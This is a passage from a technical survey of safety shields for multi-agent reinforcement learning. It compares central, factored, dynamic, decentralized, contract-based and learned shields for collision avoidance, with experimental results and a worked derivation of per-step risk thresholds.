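Changing as few agents' actions as possible can mean making a more drastic change to one of them. If blue proposes to move right and orange to move left, stopping only one of them still leads to a collision, so keeping both in place takes two changes. Making blue move left instead takes only one, because both agents then move in the same direction and keep their distance. The rule also doesn't settle ties, such as when both robots propose to advance in the corridor and stopping either one is enough. A tie-break that always favoured A would leave B with little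 experience of going first.

A central shield allows every joint action that is safe under its model, but it needs every agent's proposed action before any agent moves, and the computation required to build it grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two agents on their grid maps.

### Dividing the map among several shields

Their alternative, the factored shield, divides the map into regions and gives each region its own shield. Each shield checks only the agents currently in its region, so it handles just a few at a time. Suppose one shield covers cells 1 to 3 of the strip and another covers cells 4 to 6. When orange proposes to move from cell 4 to cell 3, the system splits this action into two requests, one to leave the second shield and one to join the first. The move goes ahead only if both shields approve. If blue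 stays in cell 3, the first shield rejects the request to join, and orange stays in cell 4.

Each shield must also allow for the possibility that the shield across the border will reject a move. So no other agent may enter cell 4 until orange has left it. This precaution makes the separate shields safe in combination, but delays agents that could have moved at the same time.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tested whether a heavier penalty could replace a shield. Pairs of agents crossed four grid maps to separate targets, and the researchers raised the penalty for collisions step by step. With independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns the value of its own actions and ignores the other agent, no penalty guaranteed a collision-free evaluation, and higher penalties made the agents slower. On two maps, the agents learned to give up on their targets to avoid the penalty. CQ-learning,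 which takes the other agent into account where conflicts have occurred, reduced collisions quickly with a fairly low penalty but did not eliminate them.

The researchers then added shields to CQ-learning. An agent gained 100 points for reaching its target and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for a collision. Neither shield allowed any collisions. The table gives averages from evaluations after 1,000 training episodes.

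| Map | Collisions without shield | Reward without shield | Reward with central shield | Reward with factored shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

The central shield raised the reward on three of the four maps. Agents with the factored shield earned less than those with the central one on every map, and slightly less than unshielded agents on two. The paper concludes that shielding does not compromise the quality of learned policies. That fits most of these figures, but not the large gap between the two shields on the MIT map. Agents with the factored shield needed only 1.6 more steps there on average, so delays at borders explain little of the gap.

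The advantage of factored shields appears with larger teams. In two further tasks, four agents moved through an open space to their targets while learning with MADDPG, a deep-learning algorithm with centralised training and decentralised execution. Over 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. Agents with factored shields never collided. Rewards were similar in the first task, but the unshielded agents earned more in the second. A collision cost only one point in these tasks, so the reward hardly reflected the harm the shields prevented.

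### Shields that merge and split

Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attribute some of the lost performance to the borders between regions with separate shields. For example, one robot may be about to cross into the next region while a robot behind it is trying to move into the cell it is leaving. They would not collide if both moved. However, the first region's shield has no information about whether the second region's shield will admit the front robot, so it blocks the rear robot in case the front one stays. This unnecessary block would not occur if both robots were under the same shield.

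Dynamic shields remove the border between shields when it would obstruct the agents. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach in the next k steps. At every time step, an algorithm groups the agents, for example by position. Agents that come close to one another receive a joint shield, which splits when they move apart. A shield is also recomputed when an agent is about to leave the states the shield covers or when its k steps run out.

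This arrangement restores the safe joint actions of nearby agents, but it requires a lot of computation in crowded situations. If all agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a central shield. Xiao and colleagues reduce the computation by considering only states within k steps, though they do not analyse how the computing time grows.

On grid maps with four agents, factored and dynamic shields both prevented all collisions, but teams with dynamic shields earned more reward and took fewer steps. The next experiments used particles with momentum in an unbounded space, where a factored shield is impossible because nobody can divide the whole space in advance. The agents had to spread out to their targets, and each could brake. The table compares three additions to MADDPG: dynamic shields, a penalty for collisions, and a barrier function. Neither the dynamic shields nor the barrier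 function allowed any collisions in testing.

| Agents | Reward, dynamic shields | Reward, barrier function | Reward, penalty only | Collisions, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −77 | −75 | −84 | 1.3 |
| 8 | −112 | −118 | −119 | 10.0 |
| 12 | −129 | −138 | −141 | 38.2 |

Collisions under the penalty rose much faster than the number of agents. Dynamic shields overtook the barrier function as the team grew, but their nine-point lead with 12 agents is about as large as the reported variation between runs. In a second task, which included opposing agents, both methods again avoided all collisions, and their rewards with 12 agents were 21 and 18.

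These shields had an exact model of how the particles move. In a further test, a neural network learned the model from 300,000 simulated runs, and the strict safety guarantee no longer held. The safety rate stayed above 90% as the team grew from four agents to eight. This rate is apparently the share of time steps without a collision, although the printed formula counts the steps with one. On that reading, a rate of 95% would mean a collision on one step in twenty. The researchers had also removed the braking action, so the test does not show how much of the loss of safety came from errors in the learned model. They acknowledge that such errors can undermine the guarantee, a problem that also affects shields learned without any model.

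In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) object that looking k steps ahead does not ensure lasting safety, even with an exact model. As in the Pac-Man experiment, an action can be safe within those k steps and still lead into a trap, and by then it is too late to recompute the shield.

### Deriving local shields from a central one

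Merged shields and border requests both rely on communication while the agents act. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) shows how to remove this need by splitting a central shield into one shield per agent before training begins.

The split has to solve two problems. First, as with the doorway, every combination of allowed actions must be safe. Second, a central shield may keep track of what each agent has done, but a local shield can only use what its own agent observes. Suppose that several agents each control a water valve and that water flows through an open valve only some of the time. An agent that sees no flow from another valve cannot tell whether that valve is closed. If the central shield's next state depends on whether the valve is closed, the local shields can no longer track that state. The method therefore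 requires that each agent can work out the same safety-relevant description of the situation, such as the agents' relative positions, and that this description is enough to identify the shield's next state.

For each situation, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action and then tries to add more actions, agent by agent. In the corridor, it might start with both robots waiting. Adding "advance" to A's list creates one new combination, in which A advances and B waits. This combination is safe, so the action stays on the list. Adding "advance" to B's list would then also allow both robots to advance at once, so the algorithm rejects it. A gets the right of way because the algorithm considered it first, and B would have gotten it if the order had been reversed.

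Melcer and colleagues compared how many joint actions central and local shields allow on the four maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions. The central shield allowed 23.30 of them on average and the local shields allowed 22.07, about 5% fewer. In a task with momentum, the averages were 21.67 for the central shield and 20.81 for the local shields. These averages include many situations in which the agents are too far apart to collide. The shields restrict actions mainly when agents are close together, so agents that often meet at doorways would lose more of their joint actions by using local shields.

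The effect on learning was small in most cases. On the Pentagon map with random starting positions, agents with local shields earned 80.3 points and those with the central shield earned 88.4. In the momentum task, when agents could observe only relative positions and not speeds, those with local shields earned more from fixed starting positions, with 82.8 points against 70.9. Having fewer allowed actions may have made learning easier there, but the paper does not test this. No shielded agent committed a violation. Unshielded agents in the partly observed momentum task committed an average of 34 violations over 100 test episodes from fixed positions and 116 from random ones.

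The local shields need no communication, but the central shield must still be computed first. Even for two agents on a grid, it had 71,130 states before simplification, though splitting it took less than 30 seconds. Building an accurate model was harder. Melcer and colleagues report that they first wrote several versions with subtle but serious bugs. Local shields derived from a faulty central shield have the same faults.

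### Relying on what teammates guarantee

Brorholt and colleagues avoid the central shield in their 2024 paper. They consider a line of cars in which each car controls its own acceleration and observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. Every gap must stay above zero and below 200 metres. For most of the cars, no separate shield exists, because a car cannot stop the one behind from ramming it, and after a crash it comes to a standstill and can no longer control the gap in front.

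The solution is assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique from software verification. The rearmost car's shield guarantees that it will not hit the car in front. The next car's shield can then assume it won't be rammed from behind, and it gives the same guarantee to the car ahead. The agents need a fixed order, and each may rely only on agents that come earlier. Without this order, the reasoning could become circular, with the safety of A's shield depending on B's and the safety of B's depending on A's.

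For three cars and a maximum gap of 50 metres, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With a maximum gap of the full 200 metres, the researchers stopped the central calculation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. A single local shield for the full range took 6.5 seconds, and the researchers reused it for every controlled car in a line of ten.

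Computing a central shield for ten cars was infeasible, so the researchers could not measure how many safe joint actions the local shields ruled out. The training results give only indirect evidence. Cost was the sum of the gaps between cars, so driving closer together was better. Shielded cars trained one after another reached an average cost of 26,435, compared with 71,871 for cars that chose randomly among the actions their shields allowed. The best unshielded team, trained with the common algorithm MAPPO, reached 16,854 by driving very close together and accepting some crashes. The two trained teams also used different learning methods, so the difference in their costs can't be attributed to the shields alone. In a simulated chemical plant with ten production units, the shielded agents did better than the best unshielded team, with a cost of 172 compared with 291.

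The researchers wrote all the guarantees by hand and describe finding them as an art. In the corridor, B could guarantee that it will wait, and A's shield could rely on that guarantee, but A would again have a permanent right of way.

Adalat and colleagues (June 2026) drop the fixed order and let the team learn which guarantees to use. Each agent receives a local obligation, such as always waiting in a certain place, and the obligations of all agents form a contract. A program checks that the obligations together imply the team's safety rule, and that the agents always have allowed actions that keep every obligation intact in any combination. Because the program checks the whole contract at once, two agents can rely on each other.

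For the corridor, one contract could require B to wait and another could require A to wait. Each contract still gives the robots separate lists of actions, so it cannot allow all three safe joint actions in the same situation, but the team can choose between contracts. During training, the team runs a block of episodes under one contract, records the reward and then tries another, gradually favouring the contracts that have recently earned the most reward. The agents have to agree on a contract between episodes but do not need to communicate during an episode. The paper proves that the team can earn as much reward as the best safe deterministic policy if some contract in the collection permits that policy, but it does not prove that learning will find that policy.

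The experiments covered six simulated tasks with two or three learning agents. In three of them, ordinary separate shields could not enforce the chosen safety rule. In one of these, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through, and the safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. An ordinary shield cannot guarantee this because the other agents might leave their plates, so the researchers used a substitute that kept the runner away from the doors. A contract that obliges the other two to stay on their plates lets the runner through.

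Where ordinary separate shields did work, contracts raised the reward close to that of a centrally controlled, shielded team. The size of the gain is hard to judge because the paper shows these rewards only as curves from three runs. The search for contracts is also laborious. For a line of three cars, the program went through 12,001 candidates and certified 22. For the pressure plates, it certified only one, so the improvement there came from the contract rather than from learning to choose between contracts.

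### When each agent sees only its surroundings

Melcer and colleagues assume that all agents can recognise the same situation. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, April 2026) considers agents that see only the cells around them and the rough direction of their targets. Each local shield lists all the situations the team could be in, given what its agent has observed, and allows only actions that are safe in every one. The shield fails if no action meets this condition.

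A designer has to specify safe sequences of states by hand, and the specification can make up for missing observations. In one example, two agents see only their own cell and never receive new information. A shield that reacts only to the current observation does not help them, but a fixed sequence of safe moves, planned in advance, takes both to their targets without a collision.

For more general problems, Yang and Yoshida compared a conservative shield with a permissive one. The conservative shield uses a single list of allowed actions for all the situations that could have arisen, so it often keeps agents where they are. The permissive shield has a separate list for each combination of observations. The table shows results for random 4-by-4 grids with nine obstacles. The agents chose at random among the allowed actions, so the results reflect how much freedom each shield leaves them,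 not their skill.

| Agents | Range of sight in cells | Teams reaching targets, conservative shield | Teams reaching targets, permissive shield | Failures of the permissive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Neither shield allowed a collision, whereas 73% of unshielded pairs and 97% of unshielded groups of three collided. The conservative shield also never failed, but it made the task almost impossible. The permissive shield worked well for two agents that could see some of their surroundings. With three agents that could see only a short distance, it often ran out of actions that it could guarantee to be safe. A real system would then need a fallback action, which the shield could not guarantee to be safe. Both shields tolerate no collisions,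 so the comparison shows the value of using observations well but does not test whether a permissive risk threshold would be better.

### Conflicts among three or more agents

Some systems save computing time by checking agents in pairs, as Jansen and colleagues did when they combined separate crash risks. Pairwise checking can miss a crash even when every check is correct. Suppose agents A and C drive towards agent B from opposite ends of a corridor and cannot stop. B could escape A alone by driving towards C's end, and C alone by driving towards A's end. Both checks involving B therefore pass, although B cannot escape when all three are in the corridor.

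Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, call such a state a "leaky corner", a term from control theory. Their system tries to keep agents out of these states without computing them exactly, which would require analyzing every possible group. For each pair, it calculates in advance how far apart the two agents can stay if both do their best to avoid each other. This distance minus the minimum permitted distance is used as a barrier function.

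In operation, an agent corrects its action only with respect to the neighbour with the smallest margin. The correction is the smallest change to the pair's proposed actions that keeps the margin from shrinking too fast. Both agents solve the same optimisation problem, so each needs to know the other's proposed action, relative position and relative speed. Training adds a penalty when an agent has more than one other agent nearby and they are approaching, so the learned policy reduces the number of conflicts the filter has to resolve.

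The researchers trained the approach with four simulated drones and tested it with eight. It had no near-collisions, in which two drones come closer than the minimum distance. A barrier function learned without a model had them in 9.1% of the recorded data, and a conventional hand-designed one in 8.8%. In a flight test with three real drones, the drones finished in 12.95 seconds using the policy trained with the filter, and in 25.29 seconds using a policy that was trained without the filter but flown with it. The second flight was slower because the filter made one drone miss a waypoint and fly round again.

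Air taxis are harder to protect because they cannot stop in flight. When eight simulated taxis merged into one route, near-collisions made up 0.021% of the data with the full method and 0.055% with a policy trained without regard to safety. The average journey also fell from 676 to 451 seconds. When 16 taxis flew along two crossing routes, journeys were again much shorter, but near-collision rates were almost the same, at 0.056% and 0.058%.

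The filter deals with one neighbour at a time, which leaves agents more freedom than a rule that forbids every potentially conflicting move, but its guarantee covers only pairs of agents. Choi and colleagues also show that an agent can avoid all its neighbours if at most one of them is close enough to threaten it by behaving as badly as possible. Even then, the neighbours' evasive moves may bring them into conflict with each other.

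## Learning the safety score when no model is given

Every shield in the previous section needs a person to supply something in advance, such as a model of the environment or a written safety rule. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) describes a shield for teams that starts with neither. After each step, the agents receive a signal showing whether their joint action caused a violation. Neural networks learn from these signals which actions each agent may take, and a threshold turns the networks' scores into yes-or-no decisions.

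Without a model, some violations have to happen before the shield can learn to prevent them. Melcer (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, therefore describes prevention in this setting as best effort. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, prove for a single agent that part of the loss is unavoidable. In their example, only one of many opening actions is valid. An agent without prior knowledge can only guess, and it loses the whole episode's reward with each wrong guess, even though every attempt gives it a noise-free measurement of the action's validity.

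### One score for each agent's own actions

For a single agent, learning a shield can be fairly simple, since it only involves storing safe and unsafe steps and training a network to tell them apart. A team could do the same with joint actions, but each agent would then need to know what the others had chosen or search through all the combinations. Ten robots with five actions each have nearly 10 million joint actions but only 50 individual ones.

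Melcer and colleagues give agent i a function Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) that scores each of the agent's actions between 0 and 1. The agent's shield allows every action with a score above a threshold t, which is 0.5 in the paper. A higher t makes the shield more conservative. The scores must ensure that any combination of allowed actions is safe and that every agent always has at least one allowed action.

The first requirement leads to what the paper calls the Individual-Global Safe principle. Each joint action also has a score, 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. The principle requires that, for every joint action, at least one agent's individual score is no higher than the joint score, so an unsafe joint action contains at least one individual action with a score of 0. Since 0 is below any threshold, that agent's shield blocks its part, and the unsafe combination cannot occur. The idea comes from team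 algorithms that split a joint value into individual values so that each agent can independently find its part of the best joint action.

A network cannot know the true joint scores at the start, so the researchers build the principle into the formula for the estimated joint score:

F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) )

The minimum is the lowest individual score in the joint action. D is also learned and takes the whole joint action as input. Because of the maximum, F is never smaller than the lowest individual score, so the principle holds whatever the networks output. If training brings F below t for every unsafe joint action, every combination of actions that the individual shields allow is safe.

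The corridor example shows why D is necessary. For simplicity, suppose the floor is dry, so the robots always collide if both advance. The table gives one set of scores that fits this case.

| Joint action | A's score | B's score | Lower score | D | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both advance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A advances, B waits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A waits, B advances | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
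| Both wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, B's low score wrongly suggests danger, and D corrects the joint score. Without D, this safe joint action would keep raising B's score. If B advances alone three times as often as it advances with A, the best compromise for its score is about 0.75, which would let both robots advance at t = 0.5. With D, B's score can stay low.

The correction improves only the joint score used in training. When the robots act, the shields use only the individual scores, so B has to wait even when A is waiting. A has the right of way, as with the local shields that the same researchers derived from a central one, but here it isn't set by a fixed order of agents. Each training update on a collision lowers the smaller of the two scores, so the right of way may depend on which robot happened to have the lower score at the start.

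### Training the scores

The system stores each step in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience from which it draws training examples. The main loss, which training tries to reduce, is the squared difference between F and a target of 1 for a safe joint action or 0.01 for a violation. Melcer and colleagues found that a target of 0 could push the raw outputs low enough to cause numerical errors. If an agent's best action has a raw output of 0, the function that produces the scores requires a raw output of about −5 for another action to score 0.01, and minus infinity for it to score 0. The threshold only has to be above 0.01.

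Two smaller losses, each with a weight of 0.01, deal with side effects of the formula. F takes a maximum and a minimum, so each training example adjusts either D or one agent's score, and the other scores can drift. A determinism loss therefore moves every score above t towards 1 and every score below t towards 0.01.

This loss uses the threshold t in training as well as in the final test. Training raises a score of 0.6 if t is 0.5 but lowers it if t is 0.7. Most scores should end up near one of the two extremes, so changing t from 0.5 to 0.7 would alter few decisions. Both points are inferences from the formula, since the paper reports results for only one threshold.

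The second additional loss prevents D from doing all the work. If D alone learned which joint actions were safe, F would be accurate even if each agent had only one allowed action, and nothing would encourage the shields to permit more. The nonredundancy loss is

( max(1, minᵢ Fᵢ + D) − 1 )²

When D and the lowest individual score are both 1, the loss is 1, and training lowers D. When the two add up to 1 or less, the loss is zero. The individual scores then have to account for as many safe joint actions as possible, which reduces false blocks.

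The shield updates once every 1,000 steps, using 1,600 stored steps, so a team can repeat the same collision many times before the first update. A rare type of violation may take much longer to learn. If the buffer holds a million steps and the system samples them uniformly, a single collision has about a 0.16% chance of appearing in any given update.

The method also assumes that a joint action in a given state either always causes a violation or never does. On the wet floor, however, both robots can be ordered to advance and still avoid a collision 36% of the time. The squared error would pull the joint score towards the average target, 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.01, or about 0.37. A threshold of 0.5 would still block this joint action, but a joint action with a 30% collision risk would have an average target of about 0.70 and could pass. By this arithmetic, which the experiments do not test,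 t = 0.5 tolerates a risk of about 50% on a single step, and a tolerance of 5% would need a threshold of about 0.95.

### Why one action always passes

The way the system calculates each score meets the second requirement, that no agent ever runs out of allowed actions. A network gives each action a raw output x, which can be any number. The softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), makes it positive, and the system then divides it by the largest of the agent's softplus values in that state, so the best action always scores 1. Suppose an agent has three actions with raw outputs of 0, −0.5 and −2.

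| Raw output | Softplus | Score | Allowed at t = 0.15 | Allowed at t = 0.5 | Allowed at t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| −0.5 | 0.474 | 0.68 | yes | yes | no |
| −2 | 0.127 | 0.18 | yes | no | no |

The score thus compares an action with the agent's best one, much as the δ-shield compares risks. Unlike the δ-shield, it can allow several actions even when one of them is perfectly safe.

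The architecture also suggests that the shield starts out permissive, although Melcer and colleagues do not discuss this. They initialise their networks with small random weights, which normally produce similar raw outputs for all actions and therefore scores close to 1. If the best raw output is 0, another action falls below a threshold of 0.5 only when its raw output is lower than about −0.88. Until the first violation, every training target is also 1, so the shield has no examples from which to learn to block actions. The agents would begin with nearly all their actions available and lose some as they collide.

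The shield always allows at least one action, which is wrong when every action is dangerous. If two heavy robots are already moving too fast to stop, the raw outputs might be −6, −7 and −8. The scores would then be 1, 0.37 and 0.14, and the shield would allow the first action as if it were harmless. More training cannot fix this, because some action must have a score of 1. If training lowers the highest raw output far enough, another dangerous action gets that score.

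The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues works for a single agent and needs to know which transitions are possible, but it estimates their probabilities from experience. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows only those whose estimated probability of staying safe is within a margin κ of the best available. The agent can still act, and because this fallback is a separate rule, a designer could use it to trigger an alarm. The learned team shield has no equivalent rule, because its scores don't show whether an action is safe or only the least dangerous one available.

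### Policies under a changing shield

The policies learn at the same time as the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues showed that learning with a shield keeps the convergence guarantees of the underlying algorithm, but their shield was fixed. Melcer and colleagues point out that a shield that keeps changing weakens those guarantees, because the same policy meets different restrictions during training while the environment stays the same. In a team, a change to one agent's shield also affects the others. If right of way in the corridor passes from A to B, A can no longer take its preferred action, and B, which has learned to wait, can now advance.

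The problem was severe with MAPPO, the algorithm the researchers used. In MAPPO, a network gives each action a numerical preference, and the action's probability is proportional to e raised to that preference. Training keeps raising the preference for an action that does better than expected. After many updates, the researchers saw favoured actions about 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the next most likely action, a gap of about 460 in preference. If the shield then learned that the favoured action was unsafe, the agent had to choose one that its policy had given almost no probability. The resulting updates were so large that learning broke down and caused numerical errors.

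The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, but it does not fully solve this problem. A policy that gives two actions a probability of about 50% each has plenty of variety, even if every other action has a probability near zero. If the shield blocks both of those actions, the policy breaks down in the same way.

The paper solves this by keeping the preferences from drifting too far apart. If an action did better than expected but its preference is already more than Δ = 20 above the lowest, the update leaves that preference unchanged. The update also has no effect if the action did worse than expected and its preference is already more than 20 below the highest. A gap of 20 still makes one action about 485 million times as likely as another, so the policy can be almost deterministic.

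Another loss moves the preference of each blocked action towards the lowest preference among the allowed actions. Without this loss, the blocked action's preference would be arbitrary when the shield allowed it again. Suppose two allowed actions have preferences of 5 and 2, and a third is blocked. If the third action's preference reaches 2 and the shield later allows it, the agent will choose it about 4.5% of the time, which is enough to try it out without disrupting the policy.

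Melcer and colleagues suspect that algorithms based on Q-learning would not need the limit on preferences, because they train each action's value towards a specific target rather than pushing it endlessly in one direction. They did not test this, and they do not report how their system performs when each safeguard is removed individually.

### Results in a grid world and a kitchen

The researchers tested the method on two tasks, with ten training runs for each method. In the first, two agents started at random positions on a grid map and had to reach their goals. They lost a little reward on every ordinary step, somewhat more for hitting a wall and a lot for colliding with each other. They gained a large reward when both arrived. An episode ended after a collision, success or 500 steps.

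The second task was based on *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks prepare onion soup together. One kitchen had a floor of two by three cells, and the other was a ring around a central counter. The cooks earned reward for useful actions such as putting onions on the stove. Collisions counted as violations but did not affect the reward.

The paper compared the learned shield with ordinary MAPPO and with MAPPO plus a large penalty for unsafe actions. With the shield, the number of unsafe actions per episode fell to zero in all three settings, though it was not zero from the start, as it was in most of the experiments with model-based shields. The results are plotted as averages over periods of 10,000 steps, so they do not rule out an occasional collision late in training.

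On the grid, all the agents first learned to collide on purpose, because a collision ended the episode and so stopped the small penalty for each step. If each step loses 1 point and a collision loses 30, for example, a pair that would otherwise wander for 200 steps loses less by crashing at once. These crashes were good training data for the shield, which soon blocked them. The shielded agents then had to try something else and ended up with the highest reward of the three methods. Agents without a shield stopped crashing only if they happened to discover that reaching the goals earned more reward.

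In the kitchens, unshielded cooks were still colliding late in training. Cooks trained with a penalty learned no useful policy, apparently because moving at all had become too risky. Cooks with the learned shield earned almost as much reward as the unshielded ones. Melcer and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may come from a slightly overcautious shield, but they did not measure how often it blocked safe actions.

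The penalty's failure in the kitchens is weaker evidence than it could be, because the paper did not report a range of penalties and a smaller one might have worked better. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) compared several penalty weights in other simulated tasks with three agents. Depending on the weight, the agents sacrificed either performance or safety, and the same weight had different effects in different tasks. This makes it less likely that the shield did better only because the penalty was badly chosen.

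Melcer and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.5 worked well, but they give no results for other values. They chose their settings by watching for stable training on the grid and then used them unchanged in the kitchens, which suggests that the method does not need careful tuning for each task. However, both tasks had only two agents. The paper also does not compare the learned shield with one computed from a model, even though ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used the same grid map for such shields, so it is unclear how many safe joint actions the agents lost because their shield had to be learned.

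### States from which no action is safe

The learned shield requires every state to have at least one safe joint action. This is reasonable for agents that can stop immediately, but a vehicle with momentum can be in a state from which a crash is certain. Melcer and colleagues propose treating any action that leads to such a state as unsafe during training. The shield would then learn to avoid these states one step earlier, and the rest of the method could stay the same. They have not tested this, and it requires a way to recognise such states.

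They point to Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, as a possible source for that missing part. Li and Azizan start with a safety margin h(x) that is negative in violation states. Their safety value function then looks at everything that will happen under the team's current policy:

V(x) = γ · min( h(x), V(x′) )

where x′ is the next state and γ is slightly below 1. Suppose a vehicle's margin will be 2 now, 1 after one step and −1 after two, and the vehicle will be safe from then on. With γ = 0.9, the value two steps ahead is −0.9, one step ahead it is −0.81, and now it is −0.729. The negative value reveals the coming violation while the margin itself still looks comfortable.

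The agents take turns improving this value, each holding the others' policies fixed, until none can improve it alone. In states with a non-negative value, they pursue reward using only actions that preserve safety. In other states, they try to minimise violations. Li and Azizan report higher rewards and fewer violations than earlier methods on simulated benchmarks.

Even when no agent can improve the result alone, the team may be able to do better by changing policies together. Suppose two robots are carrying a beam towards a hole. They can avoid it if both turn left, but they will drop the beam if only one does. Neither robot can help by changing only its own policy, so the method could wrongly settle on treating the state as a dead end. A shield based on that value would block safe actions that lead to that state. The theory also assumes a finite number of states and a deterministic environment,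 and somebody still has to write the function h.

Zhang and colleagues also learn to anticipate violations, but their agents do not need to see the whole environment or know how it will respond to their actions. Each agent observes only what is within its sensor range. A network learns the worst value that a given constraint function will reach in the future. In this paper, positive values mean a violation, so the barrier condition from earlier has the opposite sign:

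V(next state) ≤ (1 − a) · V(current state)

Here a has the same role as α. When an action breaks this condition during training, the method ignores the task reward at that step and makes the action less likely, but doesn't block it. This produces a careful policy rather than a list of allowed actions that would work with any policy.

In seven simulated tasks with three agents each, nearly 100% of agents stayed safe for a whole episode, and their task costs were the lowest among the methods with a similar safety record. Results were similar with five and seven agents in the one task where the researchers tested larger teams. They ran each method three times. When they replaced the learned function with the hand-written constraint in a transport task, the safety rate fell by about 15%, which suggests that looking ahead improves safety. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their safety guarantee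 requires the learned condition to hold in every state, which is hard to achieve, and that they have not considered environments with randomness.

They also varied a. At 0, where the margin may never shrink, the agents were overly cautious and performed poorly. At 1.2, outside the range that the theory allows, the agents became unsafe. Results did not differ significantly among the tested values between 0 and 1. The learned-shield paper has no comparable test of t, and the results for a cannot be applied to t, because a limits the change in a safety margin while t separates allowed from forbidden actions.

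### When the agents cannot see everything

Each agent's score in the learned shield depends on the full state. An agent with a limited view must give an action the same score in all situations that look alike to it, even if the action is safe in only some of them. Giving the networks a memory of earlier observations might help, but Melcer and colleagues are not confident that their theory would still hold, because individual and joint safety would be related in a more complicated way.

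The problem is hard partly because agents have to allow for one another's uncertainty. Melcer gives an example in which agent 1 knows that the environment is in state A or C, but agent 2 cannot tell A from B or C from D. Agent 1 knows that B and D are impossible, but it still has to consider what it would do in them because agent 2 must be prepared for those cases. Each further step of this reasoning can bring in more states.

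With a model, a solver can avoid the chain of reasoning by finding all the agents' lists at once. The lists must leave every agent an action for each possible observation and exclude every unsafe joint action. If the solver finds none, it can also use a limited number of past observations, although the computation may then grow exponentially. In Melcer's experiments, agents with these shields committed no violations, but the approach cannot produce a shield for every environment.

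The local shields of Yang and Yoshida, which report a failure when no action is certain to be safe, also depend on a model. Yang and Yoshida suggest that future work combine them with learned shields so that people have less to specify by hand.

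## Setting the starting threshold

Melcer and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for their learned shield because it worked well in simulation. A team that controls real machines needs a value that its operators can justify before the first episode. If the safety metric is a probability, the team can derive the threshold from the accident rate it is prepared to accept. This threshold is often so small that the agents can hardly explore, so the designer also has to decide how cautious to be at the start of training.

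### From a risk target to a threshold

Suppose that four robots each make one decision per step, an episode lasts 100 steps, and the chance of a violation in an episode must not exceed 5%. The team makes 400 decisions per episode. According to the union bound, a basic rule of probability, the chance that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their individual chances. The team therefore meets its target if every decision carries a risk of at most

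0.05 / (4 × 100) = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. The rule holds even if the risks are connected, for example because all four robots drive on the same wet floor. Assuming independent risks would raise the threshold only to 0.000128.

A threshold of 0.01 is 80 times as high as one of 0.000125. If each of 400 decisions carried exactly a 0.01 risk and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. Real episodes are usually less dangerous because most decisions carry almost no risk. A threshold of 0.01 can therefore be acceptable, but only with evidence of how often the agents come close to it.

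In a team, the threshold also depends on how the shields divide the decisions. A central shield that scores joint actions makes 100 decisions per episode, so its threshold can be 0.0005. Separate shields make 400, which would lower the threshold to 0.000125. However, if the only possible violation is a collision between robots, each collision involves at least two of them and is counted at least twice when their risks are added up. The threshold for each robot can then be 0.00025, provided that its metric is the full probability that this robot will be in a collision.

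Over 10,000 training episodes, a 5% limit permits about 500 with a violation. To expect no more than one such episode during training, the four robots would need a threshold of 1 / (10,000 × 400), or one in four million.

Safety bounds vary widely in published single-agent experiments. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses bounds between 0.001 and 0.05 for tasks that last between 40 and 1,000 steps. Dividing each bound by the number of steps in its episode would give per-step limits from 0.0005 (a 100-step task with a bound of 0.05) down to 0.00001 (a 1,000-step game of Pac-Man with a bound of 0.01).

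Such small limits can stop exploration. In the corridor, A's risk when it advances is 0.64 times the chance that B advances too. A threshold of 0.000125 lets A advance only if that chance is below 0.02%, so B would have to explore on fewer than one step in 2,500. A shield that checks both robots' proposed actions together avoids this problem.

### Which metrics allow this calculation

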